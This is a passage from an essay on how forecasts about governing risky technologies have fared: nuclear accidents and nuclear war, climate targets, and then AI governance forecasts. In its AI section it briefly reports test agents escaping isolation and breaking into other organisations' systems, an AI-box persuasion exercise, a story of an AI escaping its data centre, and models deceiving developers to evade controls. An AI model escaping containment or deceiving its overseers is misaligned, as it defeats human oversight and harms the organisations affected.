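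The study did worse on large releases of radioactivity. *Hans Bethe and the Global Energy Problems* gives the study's estimate for a meltdown in which the containment also fails as 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the expected number of such accidents over the whole history of nuclear power is 0.1, so even Fukushima alone would have been unlikely.

Experts had doubted the figures before any of these accidents. In 1978 an official review group concluded that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. Hansen and Tickner report that the study put the chance of an accident like that one between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 250 per reactor-year. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of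 the accident. Over that period, the chance of at least one such accident would be less than 2% at the low end of the range and about 80% at the high end, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with the estimate.

Sornette's team also compared predicted losses with a database of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009. Accidents that cost more than a billion dollars had been about a hundred times as frequent as the safety studies implied. Losses at least ten times as large were only about five times as rare, so a few accidents account for most of the damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) found that Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the cost of 174 accidents since 1946.

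Regulators did learn from accidents. Sornette's team found that the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, probably because of new safety measures. But the share of incidents that became very expensive did not change detectably, so operators had become better at preventing incidents but not at containing them. In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None occurred, but a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens.

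### The power stations that nobody built

Governments and power companies made a very different mistake about nuclear power, overestimating how much there would be. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission lowered its earlier forecasts but still projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share was about 20%. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay about technologies that societies have held back, blames regulators for adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. No American reactor begun after 1978 produced power until 2023.

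Regulation can't fully explain the decline of American nuclear power, because the decline began before most of the stricter rules. In September 1974, companies were building or planning 191 American reactors, according to Hansen and Tickner. They had already delayed 57 by a year or more, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than experts had predicted. Public opposition and the rules that followed Three Mile Island then weakened the industry further. In France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power, reactors supplied about three-quarters of the electricity by 2000.

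The 1973 forecasters therefore underestimated how far a society could restrain a technology that its government and largest companies wanted. But the restraint may not have been good governance, because some of the electricity came from coal instead, and coal pollution has killed far more Americans than reactors have.

### The climate aim of 1992

At the Rio de Janeiro summit in June 1992, governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its industrial members accepted the aim of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, individually or jointly. The Clinton administration turned this aim into a forecast in October 1993, when it published a plan of nearly fifty measures, most of them voluntary, that it said would return American emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. American emissions in 2000 were about 14% above that level.

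The industrial countries did achieve the aim as a group, with combined emissions in 2000 about 3% below the 1990 level. Emissions from the former communist countries had fallen by more than a third because their economies had collapsed, while those of the other industrial countries had risen by about 8%. A forecaster who predicted in 1992 that the group would meet the aim would have been right, although climate policy had very little to do with the result.

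The aim didn't apply to developing countries, where most of the later growth in emissions took place. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to 25 billion in 2000. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated them at a record 38.1 billion tonnes for 2025.

In 1992, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published several emissions scenarios. The central one assumed no climate policies beyond those already agreed, and put total carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, including those from clearing forests, at nearly 45 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's estimate is about 42 billion. Someone who expected more than thirty years of climate diplomacy to achieve almost nothing would therefore have overestimated emissions by only about 6%. The comparison is rough, because the scenario's assumptions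 about population and economic growth were also imperfect.

The outlook for the rest of the century has improved much more. The 1992 scenario had emissions rising until 2100. In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, or 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments fully carried out their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the comparable projections were 3 to 3.5 °C. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap faster than most forecasters expected, partly because governments had subsidised them. The improvement could be reversed, since the new projections also depend on governments keeping their policies, and the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

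People expected too much of the 1992 treaty and may have expected too little of later policies. Asking companies and voters to give something up mostly failed in the 1990s, but paying to develop cheaper alternatives has since worked fairly well.

### What the failures have in common

Several of these failures involved people who knew about a danger and hid it. The Soviet government concealed a whole weapons programme. Asbestos companies kept some of their own cancer research from the public. Soviet engineers knew before 1986 that inserting the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power, but the operators at Chernobyl had no adequate warning. Secrecy doesn't explain the failure over climate, though, since governments publish their emissions every year.

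Asbestos, lead and carbon dioxide do their harm slowly, so the politicians who have to impose controls are usually out of office before anyone benefits. The industries that would pay for those controls know who they are and can organise. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes strong opposition to precautionary rules from interests that expect short-term losses, and resistance from scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

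Verification was weak in most of the cases. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, the asbestos rules had inspectors who rarely prosecuted, and the climate treaty had no penalties. CFCs are easier to police because anyone with the right instruments can measure them in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that somebody was making one of them in violation of the Montreal Protocol. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply within about two years. But inspections don't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, in 2013 and used nerve gas again in 2017.

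None of these conditions is enough by itself to predict failure. CFCs also did delayed harm and had powerful producers, but those producers could profit from a substitute. A forecaster should probably expect less of governance when several of the conditions occur together, as they did with leaded petrol. These cases all went badly, though, so they can't show how much less to expect.

The four explanations apply only to harms that didn't occur, so they don't cover asbestos, lead and climate change, which have all done serious harm. No state has used biological weapons to kill large numbers of people since 1975, mainly because the weapons were less useful than their makers hoped, though the treaty and luck also helped. At Sverdlovsk, for example, the wind carried the anthrax away from most of the city. At Fukushima, the evacuation kept people's exposure to radiation low, but luck also mattered,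 because the wind blew most of the radioactive material out to sea.

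## How much does it prove that no catastrophe has happened?

Luck is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because a safe system and a lucky one produce the same record until something goes wrong. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Those 81 years alone are weak evidence of how large the risk has been, though people often cite them as proof that deterrence or arms control works.

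### What 81 years can rule out

Suppose the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war is the same every year, and that one year's events don't affect the next. If the yearly chance is *f*, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − *f*)^81. By convention, statisticians reject a hypothesis if it gave the actual result less than a 5% chance. The highest yearly risk that passes this test is therefore

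*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036.

The record is compatible with a yearly risk of nuclear attack of up to about 3.6%. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next 50 years would be 84%.

The 3.6% is a limit and not an estimate. Much lower risks fit the record too:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of nuclear use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
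| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.5% |

The record is strong evidence against C. P. Snow's view that nuclear explosions were certain within a decade, but very weak evidence about smaller risks. Someone who began by thinking that yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now be only 68% sure of the lower figure, though the two imply very different futures. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% by the same test would take 298 years without nuclear use.

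A newer technology has an even less informative record. Ten years without a disaster rule out only yearly risks above about 26%.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the risk is constant and that the years are independent. The risk was surely much higher in the last week of October 1962 than in the same week of 1995. If the risk varies, the 3.6% is roughly an upper limit on its average over the whole period, and a few weeks could still have been extremely dangerous. The figure doesn't limit future risk unless the future resembles the past. The years aren't independent because a frightening year can make later ones safer. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct communications link the next year.

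### Two close calls

Since the clean record says so little, researchers also study the occasions when somebody nearly used a nuclear weapon.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the heat inside was almost unbearable. According to Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped persuade Savitsky to surface instead.

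*12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) says that all four Soviet submarines on the mission had authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow. But surviving officers remembered their orders differently, and some doubted Orlov's story.

The second incident took place just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Moscow time. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers indicated a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Relations were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.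 The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

### Luck or safeguards?

Arkhipov could easily have been on another submarine, and a more obedient officer could have been on duty in Petrov's place. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) conclude from incidents like these that the world has been lucky. Their study for the research institute Chatham House, *Too Close for Comfort*, covers thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. The causes included a training tape that Americans mistook for a real attack in 1979, a faulty computer chip in 1980, and a research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. On several occasions, they argue, individuals prevented disaster by using their judgement, often against protocol. They ask how long people will keep making cautious choices, and whether people in every nuclear state would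 make them.

The list is probably incomplete. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a shorter article about the study, Aghlani suspects that secrecy hides other cases.

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave a theoretical basis for the view that luck has prevented catastrophe. He compared two schools of thought about dangerous technology. One holds that organisations can run it almost without accidents if they make safety a priority, train constantly and install backups. The other, founded by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complicated and tightly connected, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. Sagan found a long series of dangerous faults in the records of American nuclear forces and concluded that Perrow's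 theory explained them better, even though the lack of any accidental nuclear detonation had seemed to count against it.

Some of those faults came from the safeguards. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have cut commanders off from both the radar and the crew assigned to report on it.

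The same incidents can support the view that safeguards held. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and if he had reported the alarm as real, his superiors could still have waited for the ground radar. In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. Petrov was an engineer who knew the warning system's weaknesses, so his judgement was arguably one of the safeguards. Arkhipov's case is harder to explain this way, since nobody had put him on B-59 to restrain its captain.

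The historian Francis Gavin is sceptical of nuclear alarm more generally. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) points out that by 1947 many people thought a third world war was almost inevitable, and that leading experts later considered a terrorist nuclear attack on American soil nearly certain. He also argues that Mao's China looked much harder to deter than the "rogue states" that worried Washington after 2001, yet it built few weapons and remained deterred.

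But Gavin doesn't claim to know that safeguards kept the peace. He accepts that declassified documents show Cold War crises were more dangerous than scholars had thought, and that there were terrifying false alarms. He also suggests that the superpowers might not have fought even without nuclear weapons, since the Second World War had devastated the Soviet Union and the United States didn't want more territory. If so, forecasters overstated the risk of a deliberate war, though one could still have started by accident.

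Counting close calls can't settle the argument, because the risk also depends on how likely each one was to end in nuclear use. Suppose that chance was the same for all thirteen incidents. By the same 5% test as before, thirteen escapes are compatible with a chance of up to 21% each. They do rule out a chance of 50% each, which would make thirteen escapes in a row a 1 in 8,192 event. Thirteen incidents in 81 years is about one every six years. At a 10% chance each, they added about 1.6 percentage points to the risk in an average year, compared with less than 0.02 points at a chance of one in a thousand.

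People who credit luck and people who credit safeguards therefore disagree mainly about how close each incident came to catastrophe, which can't be judged from the number of incidents. That number also depends on how a close call is defined. Bennett, who proposes using case studies to assess nuclear risk, also counts thirteen close calls, but of accidental or unauthorised detonations. He separately lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done so.

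The evidence rules out only one of the four explanations for the absence of nuclear war, which is that the technology arrived late. Governance and luck both played a part, and leaders may have been less willing to start a war than forecasters feared. Nobody can reliably say how much each contributed.

### Scoring forecasts against histories that almost happened

Near misses also matter for judging forecasters. Someone who gave an event a low probability may have judged the risk correctly, or may have been lucky that it didn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by changing the outcomes of some of their old questions to ones that might have happened and rescoring the forecasts.

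When the researchers supposed that Iran had acquired the bomb in 2008, the proliferation experts' advantage over the other forecasters grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The researchers then imagined a wider arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also built the bomb. Everyone's scores became much worse, but the experts were still ahead by 0.36. The experts' success at forecasting proliferation therefore did not depend on Iran happening not to build the bomb.

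The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded, changing one outcome at a time. Experts on borders still did no better than other forecasters.

The exception was nuclear war, which the proliferation experts had thought less likely than the others did. They therefore scored worse than the others in both imaginary histories that included a war before 2022. Tetlock's team calls this a logical truth rather than a discovery. The exercise can't show how likely the imaginary war was, so it can't show whether the experts' lower forecasts were wiser.

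Forecasters who thought the Cold War had seen fewer close calls scored better on questions about nuclear war. But people who expected less war would score better after any 25 years of peace, so this result does little to support the view that safeguards held.

Tetlock's team recommends using the logarithmic score for catastrophes instead of the Brier score. It equals −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. Suppose one forecaster gives nuclear war a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and war breaks out. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3. The logarithmic rule thus heavily penalises forecasters who dismiss a disaster that then occurs. It doesn't help before a disaster occurs, because the forecaster who said 1% still scores better under both rules.

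### When nobody would be left to keep the record

Some philosophers and scientists think that a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when the disaster in question would kill everyone. However common such disasters are, anyone who examines the past will find that their own species has survived. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) used the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could observe, and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk.

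Their example is a volcanic eruption large enough to threaten humanity. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening over some long period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 200 planets like Earth, about 100 would have no eruption, and people would survive on about ten of the others. People on those 110 planets could check the geological record, but only ten planets, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in theirs. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high.

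The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record when nobody could survive the disaster. One example is the fear that particle accelerators would destroy the Earth. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees, the astronomer who later made the bet with Pinker, had argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without harm. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here to notice if one of those collisions had ended the world. They prefer an argument from the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

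In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks this worry is mistaken. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that their long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose one eruption occurred in the eleven periods humanity has lived through, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. The chance of an eruption in each period might be one in two or, as the record suggests, one in eleven. Among planets with survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the true chance is one in two. This effect worries Ćirković's team. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the true chance is one in eleven. Together, these favour one in eleven by about 70 to 1.

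Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would have seen it if humanity had died out. She can clearly treat our long survival as evidence that the risk is low. A human who knows the same facts has essentially the same evidence and should reach the same conclusion. Thomas acknowledges that the full argument depends on disputed views about how to reason from one's own existence, but his reply is persuasive. However, his reply doesn't make a short record more informative, just as someone who has seen a coin land tails every time should still think the chance of heads is a little above zero.

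Whoever is right, the argument hardly affects the cases in which people have tried to govern a technology. Ćirković's team was writing mainly about natural disasters. A physics accident or grey goo could also leave no observers, but people would survive to remember a nuclear attack, a reactor accident, a deadly engineered virus or the loss of the ozone layer. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving such a war, the factor of 5.5 in the example would fall to 1.06. The 81 years without nuclear use are weak evidence because the period is short, not because a nuclear war would have left no one to observe it.

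### What experts think the risk is now

Since history leaves so much room for disagreement, researchers have asked experts for estimates. In the largest survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10%.

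Earlier surveys asked about different events, so the yearly rates below are only roughly comparable:

| Survey | Event | Median forecast | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, nuclear experts | Any use in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
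| 2022, superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024, nuclear experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
| 2024, superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

All these rates are below the 3.6% limit, and the past gives little help in choosing between them. The experts' 2024 rate implies an 81% chance of going 81 years without such a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' rate implies 96%. The 2005 forecast is the only one in the table whose deadline has passed. No attack happened, so its Brier score is 0.04. That doesn't show the forecast was too high, since the forecasters put the chance of no attack at 80%.

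The estimates also depend on circumstances that could change quickly. The median participant in the 2024 survey thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. The survey came before India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 and before the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

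Williams and colleagues also collected governance forecasts. The median expert thought six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. The two most popular were a secure network for leaders to use in a crisis, and reviews in every nuclear state of how to prevent accidental or mistaken use. If governments had to decide within three years, the experts gave each policy only a 15% chance of adoption, and the superforecasters gave them 10% and 7%. Even with $500 million to promote the policies, the experts' figures rose only to 25% and 30%. They expected governments to leave effective and fairly cheap protections unused, and it should be possible to check by about the end of 2027 whether they were too pessimistic.

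## How have forecasts about governing AI turned out so far?

Forecasters have said much more about what AI will be able to do than about how people will govern it. Few governance forecasts give a date. Those that do are recent, most of them lack a probability, and some have deadlines that are years away. Several have already failed, some because people did more than forecasters expected and others because they did less.

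### Would developers keep AI off the internet?

People who heard that a highly intelligent machine might be dangerous often answered that its developers could keep it on a sealed computer. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that this wouldn't be enough. He played the machine in typed conversations with volunteers who were determined not to release it, and he persuaded the first two to let him out. Much of the later debate was about whether a sealed computer could contain such a machine, and few people asked whether developers would use one.

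AI developers did not keep their products isolated from the internet. In December 2021 OpenAI described a research model that searched the live web, and in March 2023 it announced a version of ChatGPT that could browse. Companies now sell agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and many of these would be nearly useless offline. Isolation would have cost developers most of their sales and would mainly have protected other people. Anyone who counted on it expected too much of governance, though few people had stated this expectation precisely enough to score.

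Companies try to isolate agents during dangerous tests, but the isolation failed several times in 2026. OpenAI found in July that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed the same month that models it was testing had got into the systems of three organisations.

### Would anyone respond?

Some writers expected almost no reaction to AI's dangers. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) called this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", which is close to sleepwalk bias. One of his examples is a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Yudkowsky thought people would never be able to call AGI imminent, and act on it, without fear of looking foolish.

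He was too pessimistic about what people would be willing to say. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has been closer to right in doubting that people would then act in an orderly way.

Barnett traces some of the error to a mistaken forecast about the technology. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had pictured a small team in a basement whose program would improve itself within "weeks or hours". Governments might well have done nothing in that case, because they would have had nothing to regulate until it was too late. Instead, large companies released steadily better systems to the public. This part of Yudkowsky's error was therefore about capability and is little evidence about governance.

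Another of Barnett's examples is a better test. In 2022 the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote a story about the coming decades in which one AI model tries to escape from its data centre and another hacks a large cluster of computers. In the story, the public forgets both events as quickly as it forgets oil spills. Stefan Schubert replied that people would react more strongly, because the harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

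The incidents of summer 2026 were fairly similar to the ones in the story. They halted work at two companies for weeks and added to political pressure that was still growing in September. Schubert's prediction has been more accurate so far, though a few months is too short to show that the attention will last.

### Barnett's own forecast

Barnett expected governments to adopt broad safety rules and tighten them as AI improved, though he added that the rules might be badly designed. He also made one forecast precise enough to score, and set out its conditions on the prediction market Manifold. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as questioning a model after altering its internal settings or using a separate AI system as a lie detector.

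No American law appears to require such tests yet, but this is only weak evidence against his forecast. If we start from 75%, the middle of his range, and assume that such a law is equally likely to pass each year, the chance that his forecast comes true is still about 64% after nearly three years without one.

His broader forecast has a mixed record. Part of his evidence was President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed another order that used lawsuits and the threat of lost funding to discourage states from regulating AI.

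The states went ahead anyway, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop them. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union went furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules. But the EU postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Six days before these duties were due to start applying in August 2026, an amending law came into force that moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

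Readers disagreed about how much to conclude from the events of 2023. In the replies to Barnett, one commenter wrote that governance had already gone as well as some people would have expected in only the best 2% of cases. Another, Harrison Durland, feared that governments would delay or water down their plans and then move on to the next crisis. He asked for base rates on how often political talk leads to action, but nobody in the discussion had any. What he feared fits the American executive order and the European postponement fairly well. On another forum where *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* was posted, a reader admitted that much of the community had been wrong about how much regulation would come and how soon.

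The people who forecast government inaction on AI may also have helped to prevent it. Barnett thought impressive new language models had prompted most of the response. One reader replied that years of funding and research by people worried about AI had probably contributed, by giving politicians and well-known scientists arguments to use. If so, the failure of those forecasts doesn't show that governments would have acted without the forecasters.

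### Eight years of yearly predictions

The largest graded set of short-term forecasts comes from the State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts, of which 33 were hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. Most concern research, products and investment. These are the ones that bear most directly on governance:

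| Made in | Prediction for the following year | Grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A major AI company substantially changes how it is governed | Miss | Business as usual |
| 2022 | An elected British, American or EU politician backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss | Calls for regulation grew, but no politician backed this approach |
| 2023 | American or British competition regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit | Both looked into it |
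| 2023 | Global governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit | Companies and governments made voluntary pledges at two summits |
| 2024 | The EU applies its AI Act more softly than expected | Partial | The Commission phased in duties and relied on a voluntary code first |
| 2025 | Trump bans state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court strikes the order down | Partial | He signed a weaker order, and the court has not ruled |
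| 2025 | An AI-driven attack or deepfake triggers an emergency UN or NATO debate | Partial | The UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September 2026, but not clearly because of an attack |

The grades are sometimes generous. The 2023 forecast about global governance counted as correct in October 2024, although a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI had opened for signature the month before. A regulator's attention may also end without action, as it did in 2025 when the British competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

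By a rough count, nine of the 69 forecasts expected some government, regulator or institution to impose new restraint or scrutiny. Three were right, three partly right and three wrong. The three wrong forecasts overestimated governance, and the results as a whole show no sign of a general tendency to underestimate it. But the forecasters choose unlikely events on purpose, so some of their predictions should fail even if their judgement is good. They also give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

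The State of AI Report says its forecasters were better at predicting what technology companies would do than what governments and dealmakers would do. Its figures for 2018 to 2024, which give half credit for partial hits, only partly support this. Industry forecasts scored 75% and geopolitical ones 38%, but policy forecasts scored 67%, slightly better than the 63% for research. There were only six policy forecasts and four geopolitical ones, so changing one grade would alter the comparison.

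Some of the forecasts were early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China. This didn't happen within a year, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction about the EU looks better now because the high-risk duties were postponed after it was graded. Forecasters may be better at predicting whether governments will act than when.

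### Scenarios of government control

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. A reader's tally posted under *How did Leo do*, another evaluation of the essay, lists the government project as open. The prediction that failed was a technical one, that models anyone can download would fall far behind the best ones.

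The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes governments in more detail. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly powerful AI. The US Defense Department gives the company more contracts, officials consider using emergency powers over the industry, and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions. The story has two endings. In one, an oversight committee decides to slow AI development and humans keep control. In the other, the race continues and AI kills everyone.

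The race ending of AI 2027 was written first, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful possibility. The scenario includes many small forecasts about governance, but it gives neither ending a probability, so it doesn't clearly forecast the most important thing, which is whether people will slow down in time.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Almost all the graded predictions concerned capability, computing power or money. For example, the project had expected AI to solve 85% of the problems in a well-known programming test by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. The 65% figure therefore shouldn't count for or against the AI 2027 scenario's predictions about governments.

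FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the political parts of the AI 2027 scenario with a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's timelines. The department had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop some of its limits on military use, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and threatened to use emergency powers. A federal judge blocked the designation.

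The resemblance is striking but loose. In the scenario, individual employees lost their positions in 2027, whereas in 2026 the government tried to exclude a whole company from federal work. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how accurate a story is. The dispute also doesn't show that governance was working, since the government was using its power to weaken a company's restrictions. A forecaster could correctly predict heavy government involvement and still be wrong to expect it to improve safety.

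The most systematic check, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. In April 2026 it rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, 13 as "emerging", four as behind and nine as not yet testable. It concludes that predictions about safety, security and governance are doing better than those about capability.

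His main example is an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws, about a year before a fictional model in the scenario showed comparable skill. But finding flaws is a capability, even though it creates a risk. Anthropic's decision to limit the model to about 40 organisations is governance, and the scenario predicted that developers would keep such a model to themselves. Grouping the two makes the governance forecasts look better tested than they are. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a comparison on a smaller website, separates capabilities from governance and finds that regulation came earlier than in the scenario but was weaker, while the public response was more than a year behind.

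### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest formal exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning, and won prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at about 2%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%. For human extinction from AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

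Part of the disagreement was about governance. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the teams' arguments with the institute, found that some forecasters expected regulation to reduce the risk and others did not. Some thought people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems because of the danger, while others thought people would hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient. The history of internet access supports those who expected people to hand over control. But forecasters in the tournament gave a single probability of catastrophe, which combines beliefs about the technology with beliefs about the response to it, so we can't tell how much each forecaster expected of governments.

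By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
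| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the last question the Brier scores are about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, though individual forecasters did not beat a simple prediction of no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

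The resolved questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. None of the results the institute describes concerns an AI law or a company's safety policy. People sometimes cite the tournament to show that forecasters are too complacent about AI. They were too complacent about its capabilities, but the tournament doesn't show whether they expected too much or too little of governance.

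The check can't settle the dispute over long-term risk either, because the institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimate of the danger by 2100. An error about capability could still affect governance indirectly. For example, people might correctly forecast that a law will take five years to pass, but the law will still be late if the technology arrives in three.

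### Promises and pauses

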